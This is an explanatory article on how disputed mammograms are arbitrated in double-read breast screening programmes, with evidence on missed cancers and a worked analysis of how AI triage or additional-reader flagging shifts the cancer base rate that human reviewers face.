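# Human arbitration of AI-flagged cases: evidence from double reading in breast screening

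## What is double reading, and who makes the final decision?

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular X-rays of the breast, called mammograms, to find cancers while they are small. Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram and each decides whether the woman needs further tests. When the two disagree, a third person or a panel makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), the National Health Service (NHS) in England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, about nine for every thousand women screened.

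In 2021, screening sites in Hungary, Germany and Sweden began using artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. Depending on the site, the software checks cases that people have cleared, prompts a reader to look again, or sorts cases before anyone has looked. Researchers have also tested it in place of one of the two readers. People still decide whether to recall a woman, but increasingly they do so for cases that the software has picked out. Breast screening is a good place to study how well people make these decisions, because programmes follow women for years and learn which decisions were wrong.

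### From the X-ray to the result

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in England accepts the NHS's three-yearly invitation to breast screening. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. A first reader, who may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a radiographer with extra training, looks at them on a high-resolution screen, together with any from her previous visit. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 30 to 60 seconds for a first or second reading at a centre in Aberdeen. The reader either returns the woman to routine screening or recommends recall, which means calling her back for further tests. A second reader then looks at the same images and also chooses between routine screening and recall.

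If neither reader sees anything suspicious, the woman receives the all-clear and is invited again three years later. If both want to recall her, some centres do so without further discussion. If only one wants to recall her, the reading is discordant and goes to arbitration. In Aberdeen, arbiters spend one to two minutes on an average case. The person or panel that arbitrates is the final reviewer, whose decision stands.

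A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and, if doubt remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample. Recall is only a suspicion, and if it is mistaken, the clinic usually corrects it within weeks. A mistaken all-clear has no similar follow-up and is discovered only if a cancer appears later.

Programmes use two readers because one reader misses cancers that another would catch. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, tells centres to expect that one reader will have missed about 10% of the cancers the centre detects. But a second reader also raises false alarms, so a programme that recalled every woman marked by either reader would call back more women who have no cancer. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*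 (2019), which recommend double reading, treat arbitration as a way to limit that harm.

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), now withdrawn, stated that an arbiter can reduce the number of recalls but cannot find more cancers. The arbiter sees only cases that at least one reader has marked for recall, and so can overturn a proposed recall but cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed. The choice of cases limits any second review, however skilled the reviewer. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* notes that rereading only the normal mammograms will probably raise the abnormal call rate (the Canadian term for recall rate), while rereading only the abnormal ones will probably lower it.

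### How programmes differ

Double reading is not universal. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that a single reading is the norm in the United States. Programmes that arbitrate do so in several ways.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) drew on a trial at 46 English centres. At 13 of them a single third reader made the final decision, and at the other 33 a group of two or more decided by discussion, or consensus. In Germany, the two original readers hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist, and other colleagues may join, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). At the Danish sites in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced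 screening radiologist decided alone, knew both earlier opinions, and had sometimes already read the case as the second reader. Public Health England wanted arbiters to have more than two years' experience in breast screening, to read over 5,000 mammograms a year, and to work in the assessment clinic, where they would learn the outcomes of their recalls.

Centres also differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, worked with two London centres with different rules. One arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers wanted to recall went straight to the clinic. The other arbitrated every proposed recall, whether one or both readers wanted it, as German conferences do. Under the first rule, the arbiter knows that the readers disagreed on every case. Under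 the second, the arbiter also sees the obvious cancers that both readers spotted, and can overturn a unanimous recall.

In England, the first reader chooses in the software whether the second will read blind, without seeing the first opinion. If so, the screen shows "Entered" in place of that opinion. The second reader can change the setting or look in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think the pace of work makes this rare. In their data, the second reader was blind for 34% of women. The setting matters for arbitration because a second reader who can see a recall decision may simply agree with it, and at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the case then never reaches an arbiter. Arbiters seldom work blind. According to Warren and colleagues, an English panel can ordinarily see both readers' decisions, their written comments and any diagrams of the suspicious area.

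### Measuring a reader

The table applies the European Commission's estimates for double reading to 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer. The estimates come from three studies of film mammograms.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 58 | 397 | 455 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 9,533 | 9,545 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers recalled (here 58 of 70, or 83%). Specificity is the share of cancer-free women not recalled (9,533 of 9,930, or 96%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer (58 of 455, or 13%). Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that 16,677 of the 68,664 women in England who went for further checks in 2023–24 had cancer, a higher PPV of 24%.

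Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases in a set that contain cancer. It is 0.7% among all 10,000 women, 13% among the 455 recalled women, and about one in 800 among the other 9,545. A reviewer's task therefore differs depending on which group the cases come from, even if the images look much alike.

The 12 missed cancers are the hardest number in the table to establish, because women who get the all-clear are not biopsied. Programmes instead count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some researchers add next-round cancers, which readers find at the following screen. Not all of these tumours were visible on the earlier mammogram, and some may not have existed yet. The more of them a study counts as misses, the lower the sensitivity it reports. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months and regarded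 a sensitivity of around 50% as normal on that definition. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, had two to nine months of follow-up and no information yet on interval cancers. Sensitivities from the two studies therefore cannot be compared.

### Skill and decision threshold

Two readers with the same skill can still produce different figures, because one may need more convincing than the other. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates the two things. It assumes that every mammogram gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Mammograms with cancer arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader recommends recall when suspicion passes a certain level, the decision threshold. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average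 suspicion for cancers and for normal cases, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the table above this gives 0.95 − (−1.75), or about 2.7.

If the table showed one reader's work, and that reader became stricter after a manager complained about the number of recalls, the share of cancer-free women recalled might fall from 4% to 2%. With d′ still at 2.7, sensitivity would fall from 83% to 74%. Out of 10,000 women, the reader would now recall 52 with cancer and 199 without. PPV would rise from 13% to 21%, but the reader would miss six more cancers and be no better at telling cancer from normal tissue. A change in PPV, or in sensitivity alone, does not show that a reviewer has become better or worse.

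AI systems also have thresholds, and theirs are explicit. Mia, the commercial system in the Aberdeen study, gives each woman's images a value between 0 and 1 and flags the case if the value exceeds a threshold called the operating point. The vendor offers six operating points. Raising the operating point can remove cases from the flagged set but never adds any, so researchers who have run a system at one setting can work out which cases a higher setting would have sent to the reviewer.

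### Where AI can enter the pathway

The most direct change is to use AI as the second reader, replacing one of the two people. Warren and colleagues tested this with a Google system on past mammograms, in a study called AIMS. Where the centre arbitrated only disagreements, the final reviewers received the cases on which the human reader and the AI differed. Where it arbitrated every proposed recall, they received every case that either had marked for recall. Under both rules, the final reviewers did not receive cases that both the human reader and the AI had passed.

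The arbiters in AIMS worked in pairs. They first looked at the current and previous mammograms, then saw the human reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas together. They knew which opinion came from the AI, but not its score. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of AI as second reader, the consensus discussion also covered the woman's medical history (Diagnostic Imaging, 2023). The Google system could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women in AIMS, including women with implants or with more or fewer than four images. In practice, two people would still have to read those mammograms.

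De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious version in their Aberdeen study, GEMINI. In this version, the AI replaces the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall the woman. Every other case gets a second human reading, so arbitration still settles disagreements between two people, and the arbiter does not see the AI's result.

When AI is used as an additional reader, both human readers still read each case and complete any arbitration without seeing the AI's output. If they decide against recall but the AI flags the case, it goes to one more human review. The reviewer knows that people have already decided against recall. Ng and colleagues describe such a system at four sites in Hungary, where in routine use one of three experienced radiologists decides each case alone, using images on which the AI has marked suspicious areas. In Aberdeen,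 two or three senior readers decided together, with up to three areas outlined in each view. They were instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones. Unlike an ordinary arbiter, these reviewers can increase the number of cancers detected, because none of the women would be recalled without them.

In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, cases went to the regular consensus meeting if a human reader had marked them or the AI had given them its top score of 10. The readers at the meeting had done their initial readings without the AI but could consult its results there.

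In the third arrangement, the AI acts as a prompt. Eisemann and colleagues studied this at 12 German sites in the PRAIM study. A radiologist first reads the mammogram. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must either keep or change the verdict. If the verdict changes, the case goes to the consensus conference. If it doesn't, the case goes no further unless the other reader finds it suspicious, so many flags are reviewed by the same radiologist who just called the mammogram normal. That radiologist has usually had a hint from the AI already, because the worklist tags cases the AI rated clearly normal, and the radiologist can see whether a case is tagged before reading it. The other reader sees neither the tags nor the alerts unless he or she has also chosen to use the AI software.

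Finally, AI scores can be used to decide how many people read a case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, so they did not read blind to it. Two readers could disagree only on cases that scored 10. In the rest, no one else reviewed a mammogram after the single radiologist cleared it.

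A more radical form of triage leaves some mammograms to AI alone. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system in which the AI cleared the cases it classified as normal with high confidence. A radiologist received the rest without being told which were classified as suspicious and which as uncertain.

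## What did arbitration between human readers achieve?

Arbitration has spared many healthy women a recall for assessment, but some women with cancer have been sent home as a result. Whether this seems worthwhile depends on what arbitration is compared with. Two readers and an arbiter recall fewer women than a single reader would, and find more cancers. But if a programme already has two readers and recalls every woman whom either of them marks, adding an arbiter reduces both the number of recalls and the number of cancers found. Researchers have made both comparisons, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their studies.

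### What the second reader adds

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records on 805,206 women at 33 English centres, using data from CO-OPS, a trial of reading order. First readers wanted to recall 38,295 of the women (4.76%). Second readers wanted to recall another 11,562, which brought the total to 6.19%. Arbitration then removed about a third of these. The centres recalled 32,863 women (4.08%), fewer than the first readers alone would have recalled. They still found 7,055 cancers, including 627 in women whom the first reader would not have recalled.

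The comparison probably overstates the benefit of double reading slightly. If a first reader spotted a cancer and the arbiter dismissed it, a programme with one reader would have found that cancer, but it is not among the 7,055 cancers the centres detected. Nobody can tell from these figures how many such cancers there were among the nearly 17,000 overturned recalls. According to Yee in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, the researchers called for follow-up data. They also warned that a reader working alone might not behave like the first of two.

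One region of the southern Netherlands sent a woman to hospital if either reader marked her mammogram, without arbitrating disagreements. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues could therefore follow up every suspicion in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Two of thirteen radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms, neither knowing the other's opinion. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

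Of the additional women the second readers recalled, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first readers recalled. An arbiter would have had to tell the 82 cancers in this additional group from the 530 false alarms using the mammograms alone.

### What arbitration takes away

*Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier Dutch series that gives an idea of how well a third reader does that. Twelve radiologists read 84,927 mammograms, and the second reader worked blind in alternate months. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader marked. Afterwards a third radiologist, who did not know the outcomes, reread the disputed cases and judged which needed recall. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the programme had followed those decisions.

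| | Recall rate | PPV | Cancers found per 1,000 | Programme sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader blind, no arbitration | 3.4% | 22.3% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Second reader blind, with arbitration | 2.2% | 31.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| Second reader not blind, no arbitration | 2.8% | 23.2% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Second reader not blind, with arbitration | 2.3% | 27.5% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

When the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, arbitration would have avoided 12 recalls per 1,000 women but missed 0.7 cancers, or about one missed cancer for every 17 recalls avoided. The ratio was about the same when the second reader did know.

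The review's results table lists "no influence" on the cancer detection rate (p = 0.258) but a significant fall in sensitivity (p = 0.013). Both results reflect the same missed cancers. The loss is statistically significant as a share of the women who had cancer, but not as a share of all the women screened. A report that arbitration "did not affect cancer detection" may therefore mean only that the study was too small to show the loss in the detection rate.

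A rough calculation from the figures puts discriminability, d′, at about 2.9 with a blind second reader and about 2.7 with one who was not blind, whether or not arbitration was used. On this evidence, the arbiters made the programme stricter but no better at recognising cancer. The calculation uses rounded rates and assumes the standard bell curves, so it could miss a small gain or loss. A programme with crowded clinics might still want to be stricter.

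The effect of arbitration depends on which disputes go to the arbiter. In a second analysis of the same series, the third reader ruled only on disputed BI-RADS 0 cases, a category Dutch readers use for findings that need more tests but carry a fairly low risk of cancer. Recall would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.8%, and sensitivity only from 83.2% to 81.2%. By these figures, the programme would have missed roughly one more cancer for every 30 fewer women recalled.

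These decisions were hypothetical, and people may judge differently when a woman's treatment depends on the answer. *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) followed a panel that decided real recalls. The two readers disagreed about 332 of 65,779 women. They settled 149 of these cases by discussion and passed the other 183 to a panel of three radiologists, any one of whom could have the woman recalled. The panel recalled 89 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Of the 94 it did not recall, three had cancer at the disputed site when they returned two years later.

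The panel roughly halved the recalls in these disputes and caught 20 of the 23 cancers that were found. Recalling all 183 women would have raised the recall rate at repeat screenings only from 0.8% to 0.9%. Dutch readers at the time recalled so few women that arbitration could do little to lower the overall rate.

Panels of three to five radiologists met every two weeks at a Dublin centre to discuss disputed cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports on a review, led by Nuala Healy, of their work from 2010 to 2014. Readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. The panels recalled 40% of the women in these cases and found 108 cancers, 9.4% of all those diagnosed. The researchers concluded that the meetings were worthwhile, but their data came from one centre and their records of interval cancers were poor.

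After the NHS lowered its target recall rates in 2021, a unit in Gateshead, in the north of England, also began to arbitrate recalls on which both readers agreed. According to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), recall fell from 7.1% to 4.6% among women at their first screening and from 3.0% to 2.1% among the rest, while cancer detection rose from 1.32% to 1.65%. The staff said they could not separate the effect of arbitration from that of the new targets. The abstract does not report interval cancers, so it does not show whether the extra arbitration also dismissed cancers.

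### What became of the women sent home

Norway has the largest body of evidence on dismissed cases. Its readers score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and any score above 1 from either reader sends the case to consensus. A score of 2 means "probably benign", so the panels discuss many cases that neither reader found very suspicious. Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009), in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, found discordant readings in 5.3% of 1,033,870 screenings, about ten times the share in the Dutch panel study.

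These discordant cases yielded 1,326 cancers, or 23.6% of all cancers found at screening. According to Hackney and colleagues' summary, the panels dismissed two-thirds of the discordant cases and 18% of those that both readers had marked. Hofvind and colleagues traced 117 interval cancers (2.9 per 1,000) among the 40,312 cases the panels dismissed.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 487,118 women screened with digital mammography between 2006 and 2017 in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. They also counted cancers found at the next screening round, which the earlier study had not linked to the panels' dismissals. By coincidence, the number of interval cancers after dismissal was again 117. The table compares women whose cases the panels dismissed with women whom both readers had cleared. The number of women in the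 first row and the rates in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| | Women | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers | Both, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by both readers | 437,096 | 735 | 1,650 | 5.5 |
| Dismissed at consensus | 30,242 | 117 | 277 | 13.0 |

Of every 1,000 women whom the panel sent home, about 13 were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, compared with five or six of every 1,000 women whom both readers had cleared. Both rates are slightly too low, because about a fifth of all the women had no next screening in the data. For interval cancers alone, the rates were 3.9 and 1.7 per 1,000. After adjusting for age and for whether it was a first screening, Martiniussen and colleagues estimated that women whom the panel sent home had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a next-round cancer,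 compared with women whom both readers had cleared.

Women whom the panel recalled and the clinic then cleared also had 1.8 times the usual odds of an interval cancer, even though they had been through further tests. Part of the excess may therefore reflect the kind of breast that makes readers suspicious rather than the panels' mistakes, and a better arbiter could not remove that part. The researchers also counted women without matching the site of the later cancer to the site that had raised suspicion, so the cancer may have been in a different place or even in the other breast.

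Among the discordant cases, consensus led to the discovery of 697 cancers, and another 340 were found within two years in women it had dismissed. Even if all 340 were visible on the original mammograms, the panels picked out two-thirds of the total, which is a rough lower limit on the share of visible cancers they caught. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year, and they accept that this could mean more false alarms and more work.

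A much smaller English audit looks far more reassuring. Hiscock and Hurst (2008), in *Consensus approach to discrepancies arising from independent double reading of screening mammograms*, reviewed six years of consensus decisions at a Norwich hospital and found three false negatives among 2,264 dismissed cases, or 1.3 per 1,000. They counted a cancer only if it appeared between screening rounds and at the site the panel had discussed. This left out cancers found at the next screening, which made up most of the later cancers among women whose cases were dismissed in Norway. Three false negatives are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.9 per 1,000, and its upper end just reaches the later Norwegian rate for interval cancers.

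Other follow-up figures are less reassuring. Martiniussen and colleagues cite 6.1 to 7.7 interval cancers per 1,000 after dismissal in the East Midlands of England, where women are screened every three years, compared with 2.9 after a negative screening. For the Dublin panels, Radiology Business reports eight interval cancers, and 12 cancers at the original site among 1,285 women who returned for their next screening.

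In the simulated Dutch arbitration, about 6% of the women whose recall the third reader would have cancelled had cancer, a higher figure than any of these. One reason is that Norwegian panels discuss so many "probably benign" cases. Another is that the Dutch programme had tested every woman whose readers disagreed, so the researchers learned at once about cancers that might otherwise have taken years to appear. A low rate of known mistakes after dismissal therefore partly reflects limited testing.

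The final reviewers in one Dutch study had a task much like checking cases flagged by an additional AI reader. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, by Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), pairs of radiographers read 106,093 mammograms, and pairs of radiologists then read them without knowing the radiographers' opinions. The radiographers flagged 713 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Two radiologists reviewed these cases at monthly meetings, this time knowing what the radiographers had seen.

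The reviewers recalled 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. Among the other 591 women, 28 proved to have cancer at the site the radiographers had marked, 20 of them before the next screening. The second look therefore caught 36 of 64 cancers (56%) in cases that the reviewers or their colleagues had previously passed, and these would otherwise have been found later. Because the radiographers had marked the suspicious areas, the 28 misses cannot be explained by reviewers not seeing them; the reviewers judged the areas harmless.

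### One arbiter or a panel?

Hackney and colleagues found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers than single arbiters, although many centres prefer panels for that reason. Their search produced 26 studies from 1998 to 2016, but none compared the accuracy of the two, and only five were prospective and mainly concerned with arbitration or consensus. The European Commission's guideline group found no difference in accuracy between arbitration, consensus and a mixture of the two, but the studies it compared differed in many other ways.

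Local audits do not settle the matter either. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 5,635 arbitrations over two screening rounds in Coventry, where one third reader decided each case. The third readers recalled 27% of the women, and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer. The Norwich panels recalled 46%, and 8.3% of those recalled had cancer. But the two centres' readers may have sent quite different cases to arbitration, so we cannot tell whether the third readers or the panels chose better without knowing how many cancers each set of cases contained.

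Two older comparisons in Hackney and colleagues' review hint at differences between consensus and arbitration, but their results conflict on which method recalls more women. In a Dutch experiment, consensus led to recall in 73.8% and arbitration in 52.7%. An analysis of British screening from 1998 found lower recall with consensus but better detection with arbitration. The Dutch experiment used test cases rather than real patients, and the British analysis predates digital mammography.

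Discussion may not always help, because one confident radiologist can sway the others and people may say what they think their colleagues want to hear. A Finnish team avoided discussion so that no reader could overrule another. Experiments with test sets suggest that a group can do well if its members read separately and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines their answers. Larger groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. But a vote requires several complete readings of each mammogram, and English centres, which have two weeks to send out results, are already short of readers. Discussion also helps junior readers learn, because they hear why a colleague changed a decision, but accuracy figures don't measure this benefit.

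The review found the follow-up as weak as the comparisons. Only 12 of its 26 studies gave any information about interval cancers, over periods from four months to seven years. In one Italian study, 58% of the cases that arbitration had dismissed had no follow-up. Another Italian study reported the largest relative fall in recalls in the review, 40.9%, but this is a poor guide to what an ordinary arbiter would achieve. The study lasted four months, used one arbiter with more than 30 years' experience, and recalled every woman whatever the arbiter decided.

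### Who should arbitrate?

Until 2016, NHS guidance in England required a doctor to make the final decision, either as the third reader or as the leader of a consensus review. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) then opened the role to radiographers with the right skills and experience. A practical reason for the change was that the Royal College of Radiologists expected 21% of breast radiologists to retire within five years, according to Hackney and colleagues.

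Public Health England argued that arbitration calls for different abilities from ordinary reading, above all skill in deciding whom not to recall. Besides experience and reading volume, it wanted arbiters to attend meetings where specialists discuss biopsy results, to review interval cancers, and to take part in PERFORMS, a national self-assessment scheme for readers. The director of each screening service approves arbiters and reviews their results every year. Public Health England acknowledged in its guidance that these requirements rest on expert opinion. Australia's programme gives disagreements to a highly experienced third reader, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*.

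Evidence from ordinary reading supports letting radiographers act as arbitrators. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in performance between the two professions in the NHS programme. Readers with more than ten years' experience had a PPV of 17.5%, against 14.9% for those with five years or less. The higher PPV could reflect better judgement or merely a stricter threshold, and neither result comes from arbitration.

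Experience is an imperfect guide to skill. The eight radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' 2009 study each read more than 6,500 mammograms a year, yet their individual sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Their years of experience were almost unrelated to how many cancers they found. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. A centre therefore has a better chance of choosing its best readers as arbiters if it tracks what each reader misses than if it goes by seniority.

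### Would the extra cancers have mattered?

The cancers that only one reader notices tend to be small and slow-growing, and some researchers doubt that finding them does much good. They worry about overdiagnosis, which means detecting a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, so that she has treatment she did not need. Much of this worry is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

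In Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' English data, DCIS made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive cancers that only the second reader found were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across compared with 16.7 mm for the others. In the Dutch series without arbitration, 59% of the second readers' additional invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of the first readers'. *Characteristics of screen-detected cancers* (2019) also found more favourable grades among cancers on which the two readers had disagreed. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found no difference in tumour type at a London hospital, but it included only 57 such cancers.

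Taylor-Phillips and colleagues thought that some of the extra cancers might be overdiagnosed and others important to catch early. Cooper and colleagues also treat the question as open. A cancer's small size is not enough to tell which kind it is, because dangerous cancers are also small if found early enough.

Many of the cancers that only one reader caught do not look trivial. Edwards, Jenkins and Stevens (2016), in *Is double reading still a requirement in the NHSBSP*, asked whether recalls by a single reader in south-east Wales found insignificant disease. Of the 314 invasive cancers with a recorded grade, 172 were grade 2 and 39 were grade 3, the most aggressive. At a unit in Swindon, 28% of the invasive cancers that only one reader caught were grade 3, and more than half of the non-invasive ones were high-grade.

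Interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, are a better test. Harmless cancers never cause symptoms, so finding more of them should not reduce the number of interval cancers. In three cohort studies that the European Commission combined, double reading was associated with 22% fewer interval cancers than single reading (172 per 100,000 mammograms against 220). If the difference is real, at least some of the extra cancers found by double reading would have caused symptoms within a few years. However, the studies were not randomised and mostly used film.

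The Norwegian dismissals give some support to both sides. Among the dismissed women who developed interval cancers, the median invasive tumour was 20 mm, 42% of those with a recorded lymph-node result had cancer in the nodes, and about half of the graded tumours were grade 3. These cancers were plainly not harmless, and they resembled the interval cancers of women whom both readers had cleared. But more than twice as many of the dismissed group's cancers were found at the next screening as between screenings. Their median size was 14 mm and about 20% had reached the lymph nodes, much like other women's cancers found at that screening, so the delay had not left these women with visibly worse tumours.

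The guideline group found no mortality data, so it is still unknown whether double reading with arbitration saves lives. The group's recommendation was only conditional. When it voted on the size of the benefit, ten members chose "small", nine chose "moderate" and one abstained.

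## How does filtering by AI change the base rate, and how do reviewers respond?

After AI filtering, cancer may be much more common among the cases that reach the final reviewer than in the screening population, or it may be rarer. This depends largely on whether people have already removed the cancers that are easy to see. A reviewer should recall women more readily when cancer is common, and experiments suggest that people do shift in that direction, even when nobody tells them the base rate.

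### Two queues from the same 10,000 women

Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and that an AI system has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91%. It flags 68 of the cancers and about 893 of the 9,920 healthy women. If every flagged case goes to the reviewer, the queue contains about 961 women, of whom 7.1% have cancer, nearly nine times the original 0.8%.

Now suppose the same AI works as an additional reader. Two people have already recalled 70 of the women with cancer and 350 of the healthy ones. Of the 9,580 women they cleared, 10 have cancer, and the AI flags four of these along with about 861 healthy women. The reviewer has almost as many cases to read as before, but only 0.46% of them contain cancer, a lower share than among all the women screened.

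| Illustrative figures | Cancers | Healthy women | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women screened | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 | 0.80% |
| All AI flags | 68 | 893 | 961 | 7.1% |
| Cleared by two readers | 10 | 9,570 | 9,580 | 0.10% |
| AI flags among those cleared | 4 | 861 | 865 | 0.46% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers both queues. It is simplest when written in odds:

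odds of cancer after a finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a finding is the share of women with cancer who have it, divided by the share of women without cancer who have it. Among all women, an AI flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.09, or 9.4, which raises the odds of cancer from 1:124 to about 1:13.

In the second queue are women whom the human readers cleared and the AI then flagged. The readers cleared 12.5% of the women with cancer and 96.5% of the healthy women, a likelihood ratio of 0.13. The AI's flag has a ratio of 0.40/0.09, or 4.4. The product of the two ratios is about 0.58. Because this is below one, women in the queue are less likely to have cancer than the women who came for screening, even though the AI has picked out the most suspicious of those the readers cleared.

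A flag is weaker evidence of cancer in the second queue because cancers that two people have missed tend to be hard for software to find too. If the AI had flagged 85% of those cancers as well, prevalence in the queue would have been 0.98%, slightly above the starting figure. The choice of operating point also affects the reviewer's base rate. If a higher setting raised specificity to 98% and the AI then found three of the ten remaining cancers, the reviewer would see about 194 cases, 1.5% of them cancers.

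### How much evidence should a recall need?

Let p be the prevalence in the queue. The reviewer looks at a mammogram, and its appearance has a likelihood ratio of its own, LR, which measures how much more often such an appearance occurs in women with cancer than in healthy women in the same queue. After the reading, the odds of cancer are LR × p/(1 − p). Recall is the better choice when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false recall. Rearranged, the rule is to recall when

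LR > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false recall / cost of a miss).

There is no agreed figure for how much worse a miss is than a false recall. If a programme regarded a miss as 100 times as bad, the reviewer would need a likelihood ratio above 0.13 to justify recall in the first queue and above 2.2 in the second, compared with 1.2 in unfiltered screening. Whatever weighting the programme chooses, the reviewer needs a likelihood ratio about 16 times as high in the second queue as in the first.

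With these weights, a recall is worthwhile once the probability of cancer passes about 1%. The average woman in the first queue is well above that level, so the reviewer should recall her unless the image is reassuring. In the second queue the average is below 1%, so the reviewer needs a positive reason to recall a woman.

A high miss rate when cancers are rare does not prove that a reviewer was careless, because even one who followed the rule perfectly would miss a larger share of the cancers in the second queue than in the first. With a d′ of 2.7, that reviewer would recall 98% of the women with cancer and 27% of the healthy women in the first queue, but 86% of the women with cancer and 5% of the healthy women in the second. If the remaining cancers were harder to recognise and d′ fell to 1.5, a reviewer following the same rule would miss about 41% of the cancers in the second queue.

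### The reviewer and the AI see the same image

The rule is easy to misapply because the reviewer's evidence and the AI's flag come from the same mammogram, so they are not independent. Suppose that a certain kind of shadow appears in 60% of women with cancer and 6% of healthy women, and that the AI flags every mammogram with this shadow, along with some others. Among all women screened, the shadow has a likelihood ratio of 10, which makes it strong evidence. In the first queue, 71% of the women with cancer (60/85) and 67% of the healthy women (6/9) have the shadow, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1.06.

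A reviewer who started from the queue's 7.1% and gave the shadow its usual weight would put the chance of cancer at 43%. The correct figure is 7.5%, because the shadow already contributed to the flag. In the second queue, the reviewer's evidence also overlaps with that of two people who have already looked at the image and judged it harmless.

Information that the AI has not used is more valuable. The Google system tested in the AIMS research programme uses the four standard images from the current visit (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). An arbiter who can also see the previous mammograms may notice that a suspicious area is new or has been there unchanged for years.

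### What people do when cancers are rare

Most of the evidence on how people respond to prevalence comes from psychology. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and two colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. False alarms became less common as misses rose. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect. When targets are very common, people miss fewer but raise more false alarms.

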